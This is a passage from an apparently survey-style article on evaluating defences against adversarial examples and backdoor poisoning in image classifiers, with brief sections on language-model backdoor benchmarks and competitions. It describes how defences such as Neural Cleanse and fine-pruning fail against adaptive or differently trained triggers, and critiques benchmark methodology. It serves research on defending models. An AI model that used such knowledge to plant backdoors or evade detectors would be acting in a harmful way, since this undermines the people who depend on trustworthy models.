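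Automated attacks have so far helped only partly. Tramèr and colleagues note that AutoAttack, the standard package for image classifiers, had been run on four of the 13 defences they examined. It succeeded only partially against two of them, while the team's own attacks broke both completely. AutoAttack also can't directly test defences that reject suspicious inputs.

Supporters of fixed suites argue that comparing defences requires the same test for all of them. If each team attacks its own defence in its own way, a reader can't tell whether 40% robust accuracy in one paper is better than 50% in another. A fixed suite is also easy to repeat, which helps developers check whether a software update has weakened a model.

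These are real advantages, but the comparison can still be wrong. In the table above, NegLS leaks less than TL-DMI and Trap-MID leaks less than RoLSS under the standard attack, but both orders reverse under the strongest attack. Every defence faced the same standard attack, but using only that attack favoured defences that happened to disrupt it.

Evaluators should use both fixed attack suites and adaptive attacks, and attach a different claim to each. A fixed suite supports a claim about the attacks it contains, and it quickly exposes very weak defences. A claim about a threat model needs adaptive attacks as well. Evaluators can make adaptive attacks more comparable by standardising the attacker's knowledge, number of queries and computing time instead of the attack itself. They should also report how many people tried to break the defence and for how long. Inventors who lack the resources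 to test a defence thoroughly can release their code and models so that others can try, as Nasr and colleagues recommend.

### What a certificate guarantees

A certificate is a proof that no change within a stated distance of an input will alter the model's prediction. Certificates can give a lower bound on robust accuracy that does not depend on which attacks are tested. *Position* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025), a paper on the limits of certified defences, describes the main ways to obtain a certificate.

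Bound propagation tracks the range of values that each layer of the network could produce if the input changed within the limit. If the predicted class still has the highest score in every case, no change within the limit can alter the prediction. The method usually requires a specially trained network and becomes very slow for large networks.

Randomised smoothing works with almost any network. The defender makes many copies of the image, adds random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to each, and lets the network vote on the class. Let $p_A$ be a cautious lower estimate of the winning class's share of the vote and $p_B$ a cautious upper estimate for the runner-up. The outcome of the vote can't change within the distance

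$$r=\frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative function. With $\sigma=0.5$, $p_A=0.9$ and $p_B=0.1$, the radius is about 0.64. The guarantee holds with high probability, because the estimates come from a finite number of noisy copies, and it applies to the vote and not to the original network's single answer.

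The radius is a straight-line distance over all 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 photograph. An attacker who changes every number by 8/255 moves the photograph a distance of about 1.74, well outside the certified region. When every number changes by the same amount, a radius of 0.64 covers changes of only up to about 3/255. Readers therefore need to check that a certificate uses the same measure and limit as the attacks they care about.

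A certificate also doesn't guarantee that the prediction is correct. Cullen and colleagues give the example of a classifier that returns the same class for every input, which would be certified everywhere but useless. In a study, researchers know the true labels, so they can count only test images that are both certified and correctly classified. A user who submits a new image doesn't know its true label. The image may already be an adversarial example, in which case the model can certify a wrong answer.

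Cullen and colleagues add that certificates can help attackers by showing them where no adversarial example exists, and recommend giving only trusted users access to the certificates. This is reasonable for a model behind an online service, but an attacker who has the weights can compute the certificates without permission.

Most certificates cover only small numerical changes to the input at test time. Rotating or shifting an image can change many pixels by large amounts, so such attacks usually fall outside the guarantee. Backdoors usually fall outside it too. In the running example, a poisoned network could receive a mathematically correct certificate for the answer "aeroplane" on a photograph of a cat with a white square.

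## Which architectures and datasets a result covers

A defence that withstands every attack on one network may fail against the same attacks on another network, or on the same architecture trained on a different dataset. The defence may rely on a feature that the other architecture or dataset lacks.

### Why architecture matters

Many image classifiers are convolutional networks, which slide small filters across the image. Each filter produces a channel, a map of where one local pattern occurs. Many of these networks contain batch-normalisation layers, which rescale each channel using its mean and spread over a batch of training images. The layers store running averages of these statistics for use after training, and a defender can search the averages for signs of a backdoor.

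Suppose one channel has an average response of 0.2 to clean photographs and 10 to photographs with the white square. At a poisoning rate of 5%, the stored mean is $0.95\times0.2+0.05\times10$, or 0.69. The defender runs clean photographs through the network, measures a mean of 0.2, and switches the channel off because this differs from the stored mean.

A vision transformer splits an image into patches and relates them through attention. It normally uses layer normalisation, which calculates new statistics for every image, so a defender has no stored training averages to compare. *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) lists three pruning defences (ANP, EP and BNP) that need information from batch-normalisation layers. Their results on a convolutional network therefore don't apply to a vision transformer without those layers.

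A defence can also depend on parts of a transformer that an ordinary convolutional network lacks. *DetectViT* (2026) presents a backdoor detector based on discrepancies between attention heads, the parallel units that compute attention in a transformer.

Researchers sometimes rebuild part of a defence for a new architecture. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) describes a defence that adds a decoy path to the network. For vision transformers, the researchers replaced the convolutional path with six transformer blocks, and attack success fell to about 1% or less. This suggests that the idea carries over, but the convolutional version remains untested on transformers. The attack also differed, because the attacker fine-tuned a clean, already trained model on poisoned data. The researchers note that ordinary and backdoor knowledge are then separate from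 the start. This probably makes defence easier.

### Why the dataset matters

In the running example, the defender has 2,500 clean photographs, or 250 for each of the ten classes in CIFAR-10. CIFAR-100 has the same number of training photographs but 100 classes, so 2,500 would give 25 per class. ImageNet-1K, which has 1,000 classes, would leave two or three per class. Ten training passes over so few examples per class could easily make the network memorise them and classify other photographs less accurately.

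Papers often state how much clean data the defender has as a share of the training set. That share is a different number of images on each dataset: 5% is 2,500 images on CIFAR-10 but more than 50,000 on ImageNet-1K, which has over a million training images. A defence that works on ImageNet-1K with 5% of the training data may be useless to someone who has only 2,500 images.

More classes may also make it harder to recover the correct label once the backdoor has stopped working. Wu and colleagues measured how often defended networks gave triggered images the correct label and how often they gave the attacker's label. The remaining images received some other wrong label, and their share was smallest on CIFAR-10 and grew from GTSRB (a traffic-sign dataset with 43 classes) to CIFAR-100 and then Tiny ImageNet (200 classes).

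Some of that increase is ordinary error. The network in this comparison reaches 93.7% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 but only 57.8% on Tiny ImageNet, so it would mislabel many of those images even without a trigger. Ordinary error doesn't explain the result on traffic signs, which the network classifies more accurately than CIFAR-10 but recovers less well. The four datasets also differ in content and image size, so it is hard to isolate the effect of the number of classes.

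Image size also changes the attack. A 3×3-pixel trigger covers about 0.9% of a CIFAR-10 image but only 0.02% of a 224×224 image. An evaluator who moves to larger images has to decide whether to keep the trigger's size in pixels or its share of the image, and the two choices produce different attacks.

### What 183 papers tested

Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences from 2018 to 2025, nearly all from nine leading conferences on security and machine learning. Most defences were tested against one to five attacks, on one to three types of model. Defences were usually tested on three datasets, and rarely on more than six.

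The papers also made similar choices. CIFAR-10 was by far the most common dataset, and about 20% of papers used ImageNet-1K. Residual networks, the family that includes ResNet-18, were the most common models. BadNets and Blended, both from 2017, were the most common attacks, and Abad and colleagues date all of the top five to 2021 or earlier. Tests of a new defence therefore tend to repeat the conditions under which earlier defences succeeded.

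By Abad and colleagues' count, about 58% of the defences had been tested against an adaptive attacker (67% at security conferences and 55% at machine-learning conferences). This contradicts their introduction, which says that such tests almost never happen. The count doesn't measure how good the tests were, and Tramèr and colleagues broke 13 defences, most of which had passed an adaptive attack designed by their inventors.

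The paper is also inconsistent about how many defences were evaluated on small datasets. According to the introduction, over 73% were evaluated on MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, or on CIFAR-10. According to the conclusion, 73% were evaluated *only* on these two. The introduction's weaker claim is more plausible, because a paper that uses three datasets must include at least one other. The 73% therefore shows how popular these datasets are, but it doesn't show how many defences were never tested on a harder one.

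Fewer than half of the papers reported clean accuracy under that name (about 48% at machine-learning conferences and 39% at security conferences). This omission mattered a great deal in the experiments.

### Results on three datasets

Abad and colleagues then ran more than 3,000 experiments of their own, using the defences' released code and default settings. The datasets were MNIST, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-1K. Three of the four architectures are convolutional (ResNet-18, VGG-19 and DenseNet-121), and the fourth is a vision transformer, ViT-B/16. The five attacks were BadNets, which pastes a patch; Blended, which adds a transparent overlay; WaNet, which warps the image slightly; AdvDoor, which adds an adversarial pattern; and Narcissus, which leaves the labels correct. The poisoning rates were 0.5%, 1%, 5% and 20%. The team also ran the defences on clean data.

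Abad and colleagues report 16 defences in their abstract but 15 in later passages. Their list of defences has 15 rows, but one row contains two methods, so 16 is probably right. Three of these defences only detect whether a model has a backdoor, and Abad and colleagues analysed them separately, which leaves 13 in the main results.

The table gives averages over architectures and attacks at a poisoning rate of 5%. Without any defence or attack, the four networks average about 80% clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 and 69% on ImageNet-1K.

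| Defence | CIFAR-100: attack success | CIFAR-100: clean accuracy | ImageNet-1K: attack success | ImageNet-1K: clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAD | 20.5% | 61.8% | 50.0% | 0.1% |
| PDB | 22.0% | 62.2% | No result | No result |
| Trap and Replace | 17.9% | 53.3% | 11.0% | 14.4% |
| I-BAU | 25.9% | 38.6% | 4.4% | 1.7% |
| BadExpert | 87.9% | 82.2% | 69.0% | 76.9% |
| Metasift | 47.5% | 12.2% | 0.5% | 71.1% |

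On ImageNet-1K, attacks rarely succeed against networks treated with I-BAU, but those networks are unusable because they classify fewer than 2% of ordinary photographs correctly. BadExpert keeps the network accurate but doesn't stop most of the attacks.

Metasift, which tries to pick out a clean part of the training data, is the only defence that combines low attack success with high clean accuracy on ImageNet-1K. Abad and colleagues conclude that it is the only one that scales. But on CIFAR-100, a far smaller dataset, networks defended with Metasift have a clean accuracy of about 12% even when there is no attack. This is a counterexample to the usual assumption that a defence that works on a hard dataset will also work on an easier one. Default settings that suit ImageNet-1K but not CIFAR-100 could be the cause, though the experiments don't test this.

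NAD's clean accuracy of 0.1% on ImageNet-1K is what a network with 1,000 classes gets by giving every image the same label. Measured attack success is then 100% if that label is the attacker's target and 0% otherwise. The averages fit this explanation. At a poisoning rate of 0.5%, NAD's attack success is 42.9%, or three sevenths, and a defence called Reback has 57.1%, or four sevenths, at several rates. These percentages probably measure how often the network gave every image the target label, rather than whether a backdoor survived.

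Several of the same methods look strong on MNIST. PDB keeps clean accuracy near 99% with attack success below 10%, and NAD also does well. Tests on MNIST alone would not have revealed NAD's collapse.

### Results by architecture, trigger and poisoning rate

Trap and Replace shows the clearest difference between architectures. This defence tries to confine the backdoor to a part of the network that the defender then replaces. On CIFAR-100, it reduced attack success to about 7% on DenseNet-121 but only to about 51% on the vision transformer. Without a defence, attack success was similar on both architectures, averaging 75% and 77%, so a difference in attack strength doesn't explain the gap.

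On MNIST, many defences preserved clean accuracy on all three convolutional networks but lowered it substantially on the transformer. Abad and colleagues suggest that transformers need defences that use patterns across the whole image. They may be right, but they did not test this by changing one component of a defence at a time.

The architecture can affect the attack too. Wu and colleagues found that attacks whose trigger varies from image to image generally did worse on a VGG network than on two architectures with residual connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer unchanged. They suspect that these connections amplify the backdoor's signal, but call the analysis preliminary. If an attack is already weak on an architecture, a low attack success rate after the defence is applied is little evidence that the defence works.

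Trigger type made little difference on MNIST, where NAD and PDB held the attack success rate of patches, overlays and warps to between 10% and 18%. On CIFAR-100, both defences cut the success rate of some of the simpler triggers to 1% or less, with 60–70% clean accuracy. Narcissus was much harder to stop without a severe loss of clean accuracy. Trap and Replace was a compromise, with about 22% attack success and 53% clean accuracy. BadNets, supposedly an easy attack to stop, succeeded 93.8% of the time on CIFAR-100 against a defence that clusters the training data.

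Attacks on many defences succeeded more often when more of the training data was poisoned. On CIFAR-100, as the poisoning rate rose from 0.5% to 20%, attack success rose from 41.4% to 95.3% against Spectral Signatures, which filters suspicious training images, and from 8.3% to 68.3% against Metasift. Abad and colleagues conclude that robustness declines as poisoning increases. But as the rate rose from 1% to 5%, attack success fell from 36.7% to 22.0% against PDB and from 33.2% to 20.5% against NAD.

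Part of that fall may come from a change in which attacks are averaged. Narcissus alters only images of the target class, which make up 1% of CIFAR-100, so it is missing from the results at poisoning rates of 5% and 20%. Removing one of the hardest attacks lowers the average even if the defence performs the same against the others. A fair comparison of poisoning rates would include only the attacks that were run at every rate.

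Wu and colleagues tested five poisoning rates on CIFAR-10 and found that attack success against defences based on fine-tuning tended to rise and then drop sharply as the poisoning rate increased. In one case, the backdoored network classified 99% of the defender's clean images correctly at a 5% poisoning rate and 92% at 10%. They think the poorer fit at 10% makes fine-tuning change the weights more, which disturbs the backdoor.

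They also tested ABL, a defence that isolates suspicious training images early on, against an attack that keeps labels correct. Of the 500 images ABL isolated, all were clean at a poisoning rate of 5% and all were poisoned at 10%. A defence can therefore fail completely at a low poisoning rate and work at a higher one, so researchers can't test only the highest rate and assume the defence also works at lower ones.

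Abad and colleagues also repeated one setting ten times, using BadNets on CIFAR-100 with ResNet-18 at a 0.5% poisoning rate. Clean accuracy was stable for most defences, but attack success varied widely for more than half. Small differences between defences elsewhere in the study may therefore be due to chance. The ten runs don't measure how much results vary on a transformer or on ImageNet-1K.

### A score for consistency across datasets

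To summarise how much a defence depends on the dataset, Abad and colleagues introduced the Mean Absolute Difference Score, or MADS. For a defence $d$, take an experiment $e$ with a fixed attack, architecture and poisoning rate, and run it on $S$ datasets. Let $\text{ASR}_{d,e,s}$ be the attack success rate on dataset $s$. The mean over the datasets is

$$\mu_{d,e}=\frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\text{ASR}_{d,e,s}$$

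and the score averages the distances from that mean over all $E$ experiments:

$$\text{MADS}_d=\frac{1}{E\,S}\sum_{e=1}^{E}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\left|\text{ASR}_{d,e,s}-\mu_{d,e}\right|$$

Suppose a defence holds attack success to 5% on two datasets but lets it reach 95% on a third. The mean is 35%, the distances from it are 30, 30 and 60 points, and the MADS is their average, 40. With three datasets the MADS cannot exceed about 44, so this is close to the worst possible result. A low MADS shows only that attack success is consistent across datasets. A useless defence that leaves attack success at 90% on every dataset gets a MADS of 0, the best possible score.

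The same point holds for the study's measurements of undefended networks. On ResNet-18, WaNet succeeds 56.4% of the time on MNIST, 47.9% on CIFAR-100 and 49.0% on ImageNet-1K, so having no defence would give a MADS of about 3.5. The corresponding rates for AdvDoor are 5.9%, 99.2% and 0.02%, which would give a MADS of about 43. That inconsistency comes entirely from the attack, which barely works on two of the three datasets.

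Trap and Replace, I-BAU and PDB scored close to zero in the study by Abad and colleagues, who warn that the first two destroy clean accuracy on ImageNet-1K, although the averages for Trap and Replace are closer to 14% than to zero. PDB has no results on ImageNet-1K, so its score can reflect consistency on at most two datasets.

Replacing attack success in the formula with $\Delta$, the drop in attack success that the defence causes, would remove variation due to the attack. The formula would still give a good score to a defence that has no effect on any dataset. Readers also need the effect on the dataset where the defence works worst, and the clean accuracy on every dataset.

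### Runs that never finished

Three of the 13 defences, including PDB, did not finish on ImageNet-1K within ten hours, so the results for that dataset cover the other ten, some of them with gaps. Several runs failed because they needed over 300 gigabytes of memory. Leaving out time-outs and two of the detectors, Abad and colleagues count 2,798 successful experiments, which took more than 170 days of computing.

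Leaving failed runs out of an average can make a defence look more effective than it is. Suppose a defence is run on twelve networks. It finishes on seven, where attacks then succeed 10% of the time, and times out on the other five. The reported average is 10%. If the owners of the other five networks have to use them undefended, and attacks on them succeed 80% of the time, the average over all twelve is about 39%.

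When nobody knows what the missing results would have been, researchers can calculate the extremes. With $m$ finished runs out of $n$ and an average of $\bar a$ over the finished ones, the full average must satisfy

$$\frac{m}{n}\,\bar a\ \le\ a_{\text{all}}\ \le\ \frac{m}{n}\,\bar a+\frac{n-m}{n}$$

In the example, this gives a range from about 6% to 47.5%. The range is wide because five of the twelve runs are missing. Researchers should report the number of finished runs next to every average, and count a time-out as a practical failure for anyone with the same computing budget.

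An attack can also be missing because it did not work. Without any defence, AdvDoor and Narcissus succeed less than 6% of the time on MNIST and less than 2% on ImageNet-1K, and Abad and colleagues leave some of these results out. This is reasonable, because testing a defence against an attack that already fails reveals little about the defence. But the remaining ImageNet-1K results mainly concern BadNets, Blended and WaNet. Metasift succeeds against those three attacks, but the results don't show how well it would work on ImageNet-1K against an effective attack that keeps labels correct.

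Abad and colleagues also acknowledge that they tested only image classifiers, that their 16 defences are a small selection from the field, and that default hyperparameters probably made several defences look worse than they could be. Their results are good evidence that a defence used as released may fail on a new dataset, but weaker evidence that the underlying idea fails there.

### Why changing one factor at a time is not enough

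Many researchers choose one main setting and then change the architecture, the dataset and the attack in turn. This is cheap, but it can't reveal an interaction, where the effect of changing one factor depends on another. These invented attack success rates for a defended network show the problem:

| | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet-1K |
|---|---|---|
| Residual network | 5% | 10% |
| Vision transformer | 8% | 85% |

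A study that starts from the residual network on CIFAR-10 and changes one factor at a time measures 5% for that baseline, 10% with the larger dataset and 8% with the transformer. Changing both gives 85%, although adding the two separate increases to the baseline would predict only about 13%. Perhaps the transformer can recover from pruning with 250 clean photographs per class but not with two or three, while the residual network can recover with either.

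Write $Y_{00}$ for the result in the main setting, $Y_{10}$ and $Y_{01}$ for the results after changing only the architecture or only the dataset, and $Y_{11}$ for the result after changing both. The interaction is

$$I=Y_{11}-Y_{10}-Y_{01}+Y_{00}$$

Here $I$ is $85-8-10+5$, or 72 points. The calculation combines the errors of all four results. If each result comes from one independent run with a standard deviation of $\sigma$, $I$ has a standard deviation of $2\sigma$. If $\sigma$ is five points, an interaction of ten points could easily be chance.

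Real interactions can be just as large. Abad and colleagues measured these success rates for Blended on undefended networks, averaged over poisoning rates:

| | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-1K |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 37.0% | 87.2% |
| ViT-B/16 | 99.5% | 90.8% |

Moving from CIFAR-100 to ImageNet-1K raises the attack's success rate a great deal on VGG-19 but lowers it slightly on the transformer. Starting from the VGG-19 result on CIFAR-100 and adding the separate effects of changing the dataset and the architecture would predict an impossible success rate of about 150% for the transformer on ImageNet-1K.

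The rows may differ in pretraining as well as architecture. The transformer reaches 91% clean accuracy on CIFAR-100, far more than such a model would normally achieve if trained only on that dataset's 50,000 training images. It almost certainly started from weights trained on other images. Part of the apparent effect of architecture could therefore come from pretraining, and separating the two would require a pretrained VGG-19 or a transformer trained from scratch.

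A defence's result can also depend on how the dataset interacts with the network's configuration, such as the precision of its weights. *Quantization Blindspots* (2025) tests the backdoor detector Neural Cleanse on networks whose weights have been compressed to fewer bits. For each class, Neural Cleanse searches for the smallest pattern that makes the network assign images to that class, and it reports a backdoor if one class needs an unusually small pattern. At full precision, it found the backdoor in a CIFAR-10 network. With four-bit weights, it still worked on GTSRB but failed on CIFAR-10.

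Compression had reduced clean accuracy from 90.8% to 52.7% on CIFAR-10, but only from 96.0% to 95.6% on GTSRB. Few people would deploy the damaged CIFAR-10 network, so the missed detection has limited practical importance. Still, it shows that testing compression only on traffic signs would have given the wrong impression.

An older study, *Quantization Backdoors to Deep Learning Commercial Frameworks* (2021), reports a similar pattern for backdoors that become active only after compression. Neural Cleanse detected them in some combinations of model and dataset, such as VGG16 with MNIST and ResNet50 with CIFAR-10, and missed them in others. Neural Cleanse also needed careful tuning for the dataset, the model and even the shape of the trigger.

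A study can include several architectures and datasets without testing every architecture on every dataset. The inventors of the decoy-shortcut defence cite consistent results on three architectures and two datasets as evidence of strong generalisation. In the tables they cite, two of the networks appear only with CIFAR-10 and the third only with GTSRB. If results had differed between the datasets, readers couldn't have told whether the network or the dataset was responsible. All three networks also belong to the residual family, although the inventors tested transformers and ImageNet-1K separately.

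With the five attacks, four architectures, three datasets and four poisoning rates that Abad and colleagues used, a full grid has 240 settings for each defence, while changing one factor at a time requires 13. A compromise would be to cross the architectures with the datasets, which takes 12 settings, and vary the attack and the poisoning rate separately, which adds seven. These 19 settings would reveal interactions between architecture and dataset, but not those involving the attack or the poisoning rate.

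### TrojanZoo and BackdoorBench

Separate teams rarely produce comparable results, because each picks its own settings. *TrojanZoo* (Pang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of two attacks whose original papers used different datasets, networks, and trigger shapes, sizes and transparencies. It introduced an open platform for running attacks and defences under common conditions. BackdoorBench later did the same with more methods.

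| | TrojanZoo | BackdoorBench | Abad and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 8 | 20, of which 12 in the main grid | 5 |
| Defences | 14 | 32, of which 16 in the main grid | 16 |
| Architectures | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Datasets | 6 | 4 | 3 |

TrojanZoo has the wider choice of datasets and architectures, and is strongest at analysing individual attacks and defences. It measures attacks in six ways and defences in ten, and users can adapt an attack to a defence. Pang and colleagues found that adaptive attacks could often evade individual defences. They contrast the platform with TrojAI, a contest that supplies over 10,000 backdoored models but keeps the attacks fixed and secret. A contestant who fails can't easily tell which kind of attack was responsible.

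BackdoorBench puts more weight on covering combinations. Crossing its 12 attacks, 16 defences, four architectures, four datasets and five poisoning rates would give 15,360 pairs of attack and defence, but Wu and colleagues report 11,492, about a quarter fewer. Some of the gap may be due to defences that need batch-normalisation layers, which not every architecture in the grid has.

Most defences did much worse on Tiny ImageNet than on the three datasets with fewer classes, which agrees with the results on ImageNet-1K. However, this comparison uses one architecture at a 5% poisoning rate, and the hyperparameter sensitivity tests use the same architecture on CIFAR-10 only. The wider grid of results, which readers need to check for interactions, is on the project's website.

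BackdoorBench also summarises each result in a single number, the defence effectiveness rate. If the defence lowers attack success by $a$ and clean accuracy by $c$, both as fractions and neither below zero, the rate is

$$\text{DER}=\frac{a-c+1}{2}$$

Unlike MADS, this measure takes clean accuracy into account, but it can still favour a defence that ruins the network. Doing nothing scores 0.5. A defence that reduces attack success from 100% to 0% and clean accuracy from 70% to 0% scores 0.65, slightly more than the 0.625 for a defence that cuts attack success by 25 points without reducing clean accuracy. The problem is worse on hard datasets, where the network has less clean accuracy to lose.

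The version of BackdoorBench that Wu and colleagues published in the *International Journal of Computer Vision* in August 2025 has the same number of attacks, defences and evaluated pairs as the earlier version, but it has 23 analysis tools instead of 18.

### Newer benchmarks beyond images

The TrojanZoo paper describes the benchmark as extensible to other kinds of data, but Yu et al. (2024), who built a benchmark for several kinds of data, call TrojanZoo difficult to extend. For language models, *BackdoorLLM* (Li et al., 2025) covers eight attack strategies, seven scenarios, six model architectures and seven defences. These benchmarks widen the field's coverage, but they don't broaden the results for an image-classifier defence until someone adapts the defence and tests it on them.

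A competition that ended in February 2026 tested defences for language models. According to IEEE SaTML's *Call for Participation*, its three tracks covered text generation, classification in English and classification in more than 35 languages. The organisers poisoned each model with a different, undisclosed method. This prevents contestants from tuning a defence to a known attack, but it has the drawback that Pang and colleagues saw in TrojAI.

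On the Anti-BAD competition website, models trained on clean data scored 87.45 overall, and a simple baseline that averages the weights of several backdoored models scored 81.15. The gap varied widely between tasks. The baseline beat the clean models on two of the six tasks and trailed them by almost 17 points on another. The winning entry scored higher overall than the clean models, so their score is not an upper limit.

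## Telling a faulty setup from a defence that does not generalise

Each new architecture, dataset or kind of data puts a defence in a setting for which its inventors never configured it. If attacks succeed against the defended network there, four explanations are possible:

- The port contains a mistake, so the code no longer implements the defence.
- The code is correct, but settings such as the learning rate don't suit the new data or network.
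- The attack does not work properly in the new setting, or the network under attack is badly trained.
- The method itself has a limit.

A defence's failure tells us about its external validity only if a limit of the method caused it, but the attack success rate alone can't distinguish that cause from others, such as a faulty setup. If a backdoor works 30% of the time on an undefended network and 28% of the time on a defended one, the defence appears useless, but the attack had implanted only a weak backdoor for it to remove.

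### Copied values and repeated procedures

An evaluator testing a defence on a new dataset can copy the inventors' settings or repeat the procedure that produced them. Suppose the inventors of a pruning defence removed neurons until clean accuracy fell by two points, which on CIFAR-10 meant removing 60% of them. An evaluator who copies the setting also prunes 60% on the new dataset, while one who repeats the procedure prunes until clean accuracy on that dataset falls by two points, which might happen at 35%.

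Write $H$ for the candidate settings and $J(h;s)$ for the score by which the inventors judged setting $h$ on dataset $s$. On the original dataset $s_0$ they chose

$$h_0=\arg\max_{h\in H}J(h;s_0)$$

Copying the settings means using $h_0$ on a new dataset $s_1$, while repeating the procedure means choosing the $h$ that maximises $J(h;s_1)$. The two methods often give different values for settings that depend on the length of training or the amount of data.

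Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026) found such a case in BackdoorBench, which they report in *TARE*. Training schedules usually lower the learning rate over time to help the network converge. For three attacks (WaNet, BPP and Input-Aware), the original code lowered it after 100, 200, 300 and 400 epochs, in runs of 600 to 1,000 epochs. BackdoorBench shortened the runs to 100 epochs but kept the reductions at the same epochs, so the learning rate never fell.

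When Xu and colleagues replaced the schedule, WaNet planted a working backdoor in all eleven runs instead of eight, and the poisoned network's clean accuracy rose from 90.05% to 92.69%. The copied schedule had also made defences that retrain the network look better than they were. Xu and colleagues ran fine-tuning, fine-pruning and NAD on networks trained with too few poisoned images to plant a backdoor. The defences raised clean accuracy by 1.84 points on average with the copied schedule, because they gave the network training it had missed, but lowered it by 0.78 points with the working schedule.

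The schedule also affected whether the defences removed a backdoor. Against BadNets, the three defences succeeded in all 33 runs with its normal schedule, but in only 15 of 33 when Xu and colleagues used the schedule that never lowers the learning rate. An evaluator who saw only the second set of runs could easily have blamed the defences.

Researchers can repeat a procedure only if its inventors describe it. According to Abad and colleagues, most defences have settings that their inventors found by experiment, without a clear strategy for choosing them in an unfamiliar context.

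### Default settings or tuning

Abad and colleagues call their decision to use default values "the only fair (and realistic) one". Using defaults prevents the evaluator from favouring a method, and many users would run the released code unchanged. But each default was chosen using particular data, so a defence configured for small photographs has an advantage on CIFAR-100 over one configured for faces, even if the evaluator treats both alike.

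A defence's default settings can also reflect knowledge of the attack. *Anti-Backdoor Learning* (2021), which introduced ABL, compares four epochs for switching from isolating suspicious images to unlearning them. Epoch 20 gave the best results against four known attacks, so a defender who adopts it benefits from tests against those attacks.

Tuning lets each method adapt, but the obvious way to choose a setting is to measure attack success, which a defender who doesn't know the trigger can't do. BackdoorBench chooses ANP's pruning threshold this way, using the test set. Xu and colleagues replaced this with a rule that doesn't use attack success. On networks without a backdoor, the clean accuracy lost to ANP rose from 2.49 to 6.44 points, so the usual figure understates how much accuracy a real defender would lose.

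Some competitions give participants examples of poisoned and clean models for tuning. *A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models* (2024) argues that tuning on known poisoned models amounts to a "supervised defense", and that a defender with a known clean model could use that model instead.

The unequal effort that produces weak baselines can also affect tuning. *Universal Backdoor Attacks* (2023), which presents an attack on ImageNet-1K, reports that retuning fine-tuning and fine-pruning brought no significant improvement over earlier settings. However, the researchers reduced pruning to keep the loss of clean accuracy within 2%, and they accept that a defender willing to lose more accuracy could weaken the backdoor further.

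Tuning with full knowledge of the attack is still useful for showing that a defence fails. If $a(h)$ is the attack success rate with setting $h$, a defender who chooses from $H$ without this knowledge gets a setting $h_{\text{blind}}$ with

$$a(h_{\text{blind}})\ \ge\ \min_{h\in H}a(h)$$

If attacks still succeed at the best setting in $H$, no defender choosing from $H$ can do better, apart from chance variation between runs. Even if the best setting stops the attack, a defender may be unable to find it.

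### An equal tuning budget without attack labels

A compromise is to give every defence the same number of trials and the same clean data, and to choose settings without using the real trigger or knowing which training examples are poisoned. Clean accuracy can't be the only criterion, because a defence that changes nothing would usually score best.

One solution is for the defender to create a practice attack. Lukas and Kerschbaum (2023), in *Pick your Poison*, poison a model with BadNets using trusted data and search 20 configurations for each defence and dataset. They measure a repair by clean accuracy minus attack success, which could also be the score for such a search. A setting with 90% accuracy and 20% attack success scores 70 points, and one with 86% and 5% scores 81, so the defender would choose the second for use against unknown attacks.

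Other methods do not rely on a single practice attack. *Mithridates* (2023) searches for training settings that preserve accuracy and have high estimated resistance to unknown backdoors. *Defending Neural Backdoors via Generative Distribution Modeling* (2019) describes a defence with a parameter that depends on the attack's strength. If the strength is unknown, the defender combines models built with several values of the parameter.

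With an equal budget of 20 trials in each of 19 settings, a single defence needs 380 runs before anyone repeats them with new seeds. Twenty trials cover a single hyperparameter well, but five hyperparameters with three values each have 243 combinations. Wu and colleagues found that most attacks and defences are sensitive to a few critical hyperparameters, so evaluators should use most of the trials on those.

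The practice attack may also be so similar to the real one that it gives away information about it, or so different that the chosen settings may not work against the real attack. The choice of which range of values to search can also favour one defence. Lukas and Kerschbaum included their own defence in their comparison, so even with equal budgets they could have chosen more suitable ranges for it. Evaluators can reduce this risk by publishing the ranges and reporting default and tuned results side by side.

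### Attacks that break a defence's assumptions

Changing how the attacker trains the backdoor can defeat defences for image classifiers, as it did detectors for language models. Veldanda and Garg (2020), in *On Evaluating Neural Network Backdoor Defenses*, built nine backdoored networks for recognising digits, everyday objects, traffic signs and faces. Every trigger worked more than 90% of the time without a defence, so weak attacks can't explain the defences' failures.

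Veldanda and Garg tested fine-pruning against a face-recognition backdoor that sunglasses activate. Fine-pruning had stopped this backdoor in its original evaluation, but it failed when they trained the backdoor with different hyperparameters. In the new network, the neurons that responded to the trigger also responded to clean images, so pruning neurons that were inactive on clean images left the backdoor in place. A faulty implementation is an unlikely explanation, because Garg co-invented fine-pruning and the neurons' activations explain the failure.

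The table gives attack success rates for five of the nine networks. In some cases, Veldanda and Garg had to give Neural Cleanse the attacker's target class.

| Trigger | No defence | Fine-pruning | Neural Cleanse | Target class given to Neural Cleanse? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunglasses | 99.98% | 95.97% | 38.09% | Yes |
| Fixed noise, labels left correct | 100% | 14.68% | 4.77% | Yes |
| Post-it note | 99.82% | 99.69% | 12.39% | No |
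| Photo filter | 90.06% | 45.5% | 28.99% | No |
| Yellow triangle and red square together | 99.9% | 99.62% | 99.82% | Yes |

Neural Cleanse assumes that the trigger is small and in one piece. The last trigger has two separate parts, and the defence failed against it even when given information that a real defender would lack. This is stronger evidence of a limit in the defence than a failure without that information would be.

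Fine-pruning clearly succeeded only against the fixed noise, on an MNIST network that was probably badly trained. The defence raised the network's clean accuracy from 89.02% to 99.13%, but even simple networks normally exceed 98% on MNIST. The success is therefore less convincing, because the extra training may have contributed to the drop in attack success.

Veldanda and Garg also distinguished failures from cases outside a defence's scope. The generative defence requires the trigger's size and position, so they marked it "out of scope" for the five networks where they could not supply them. It timed out on a sixth network. Counting all six as failed repairs would have hidden this difference.

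### Three detectors run from their original code

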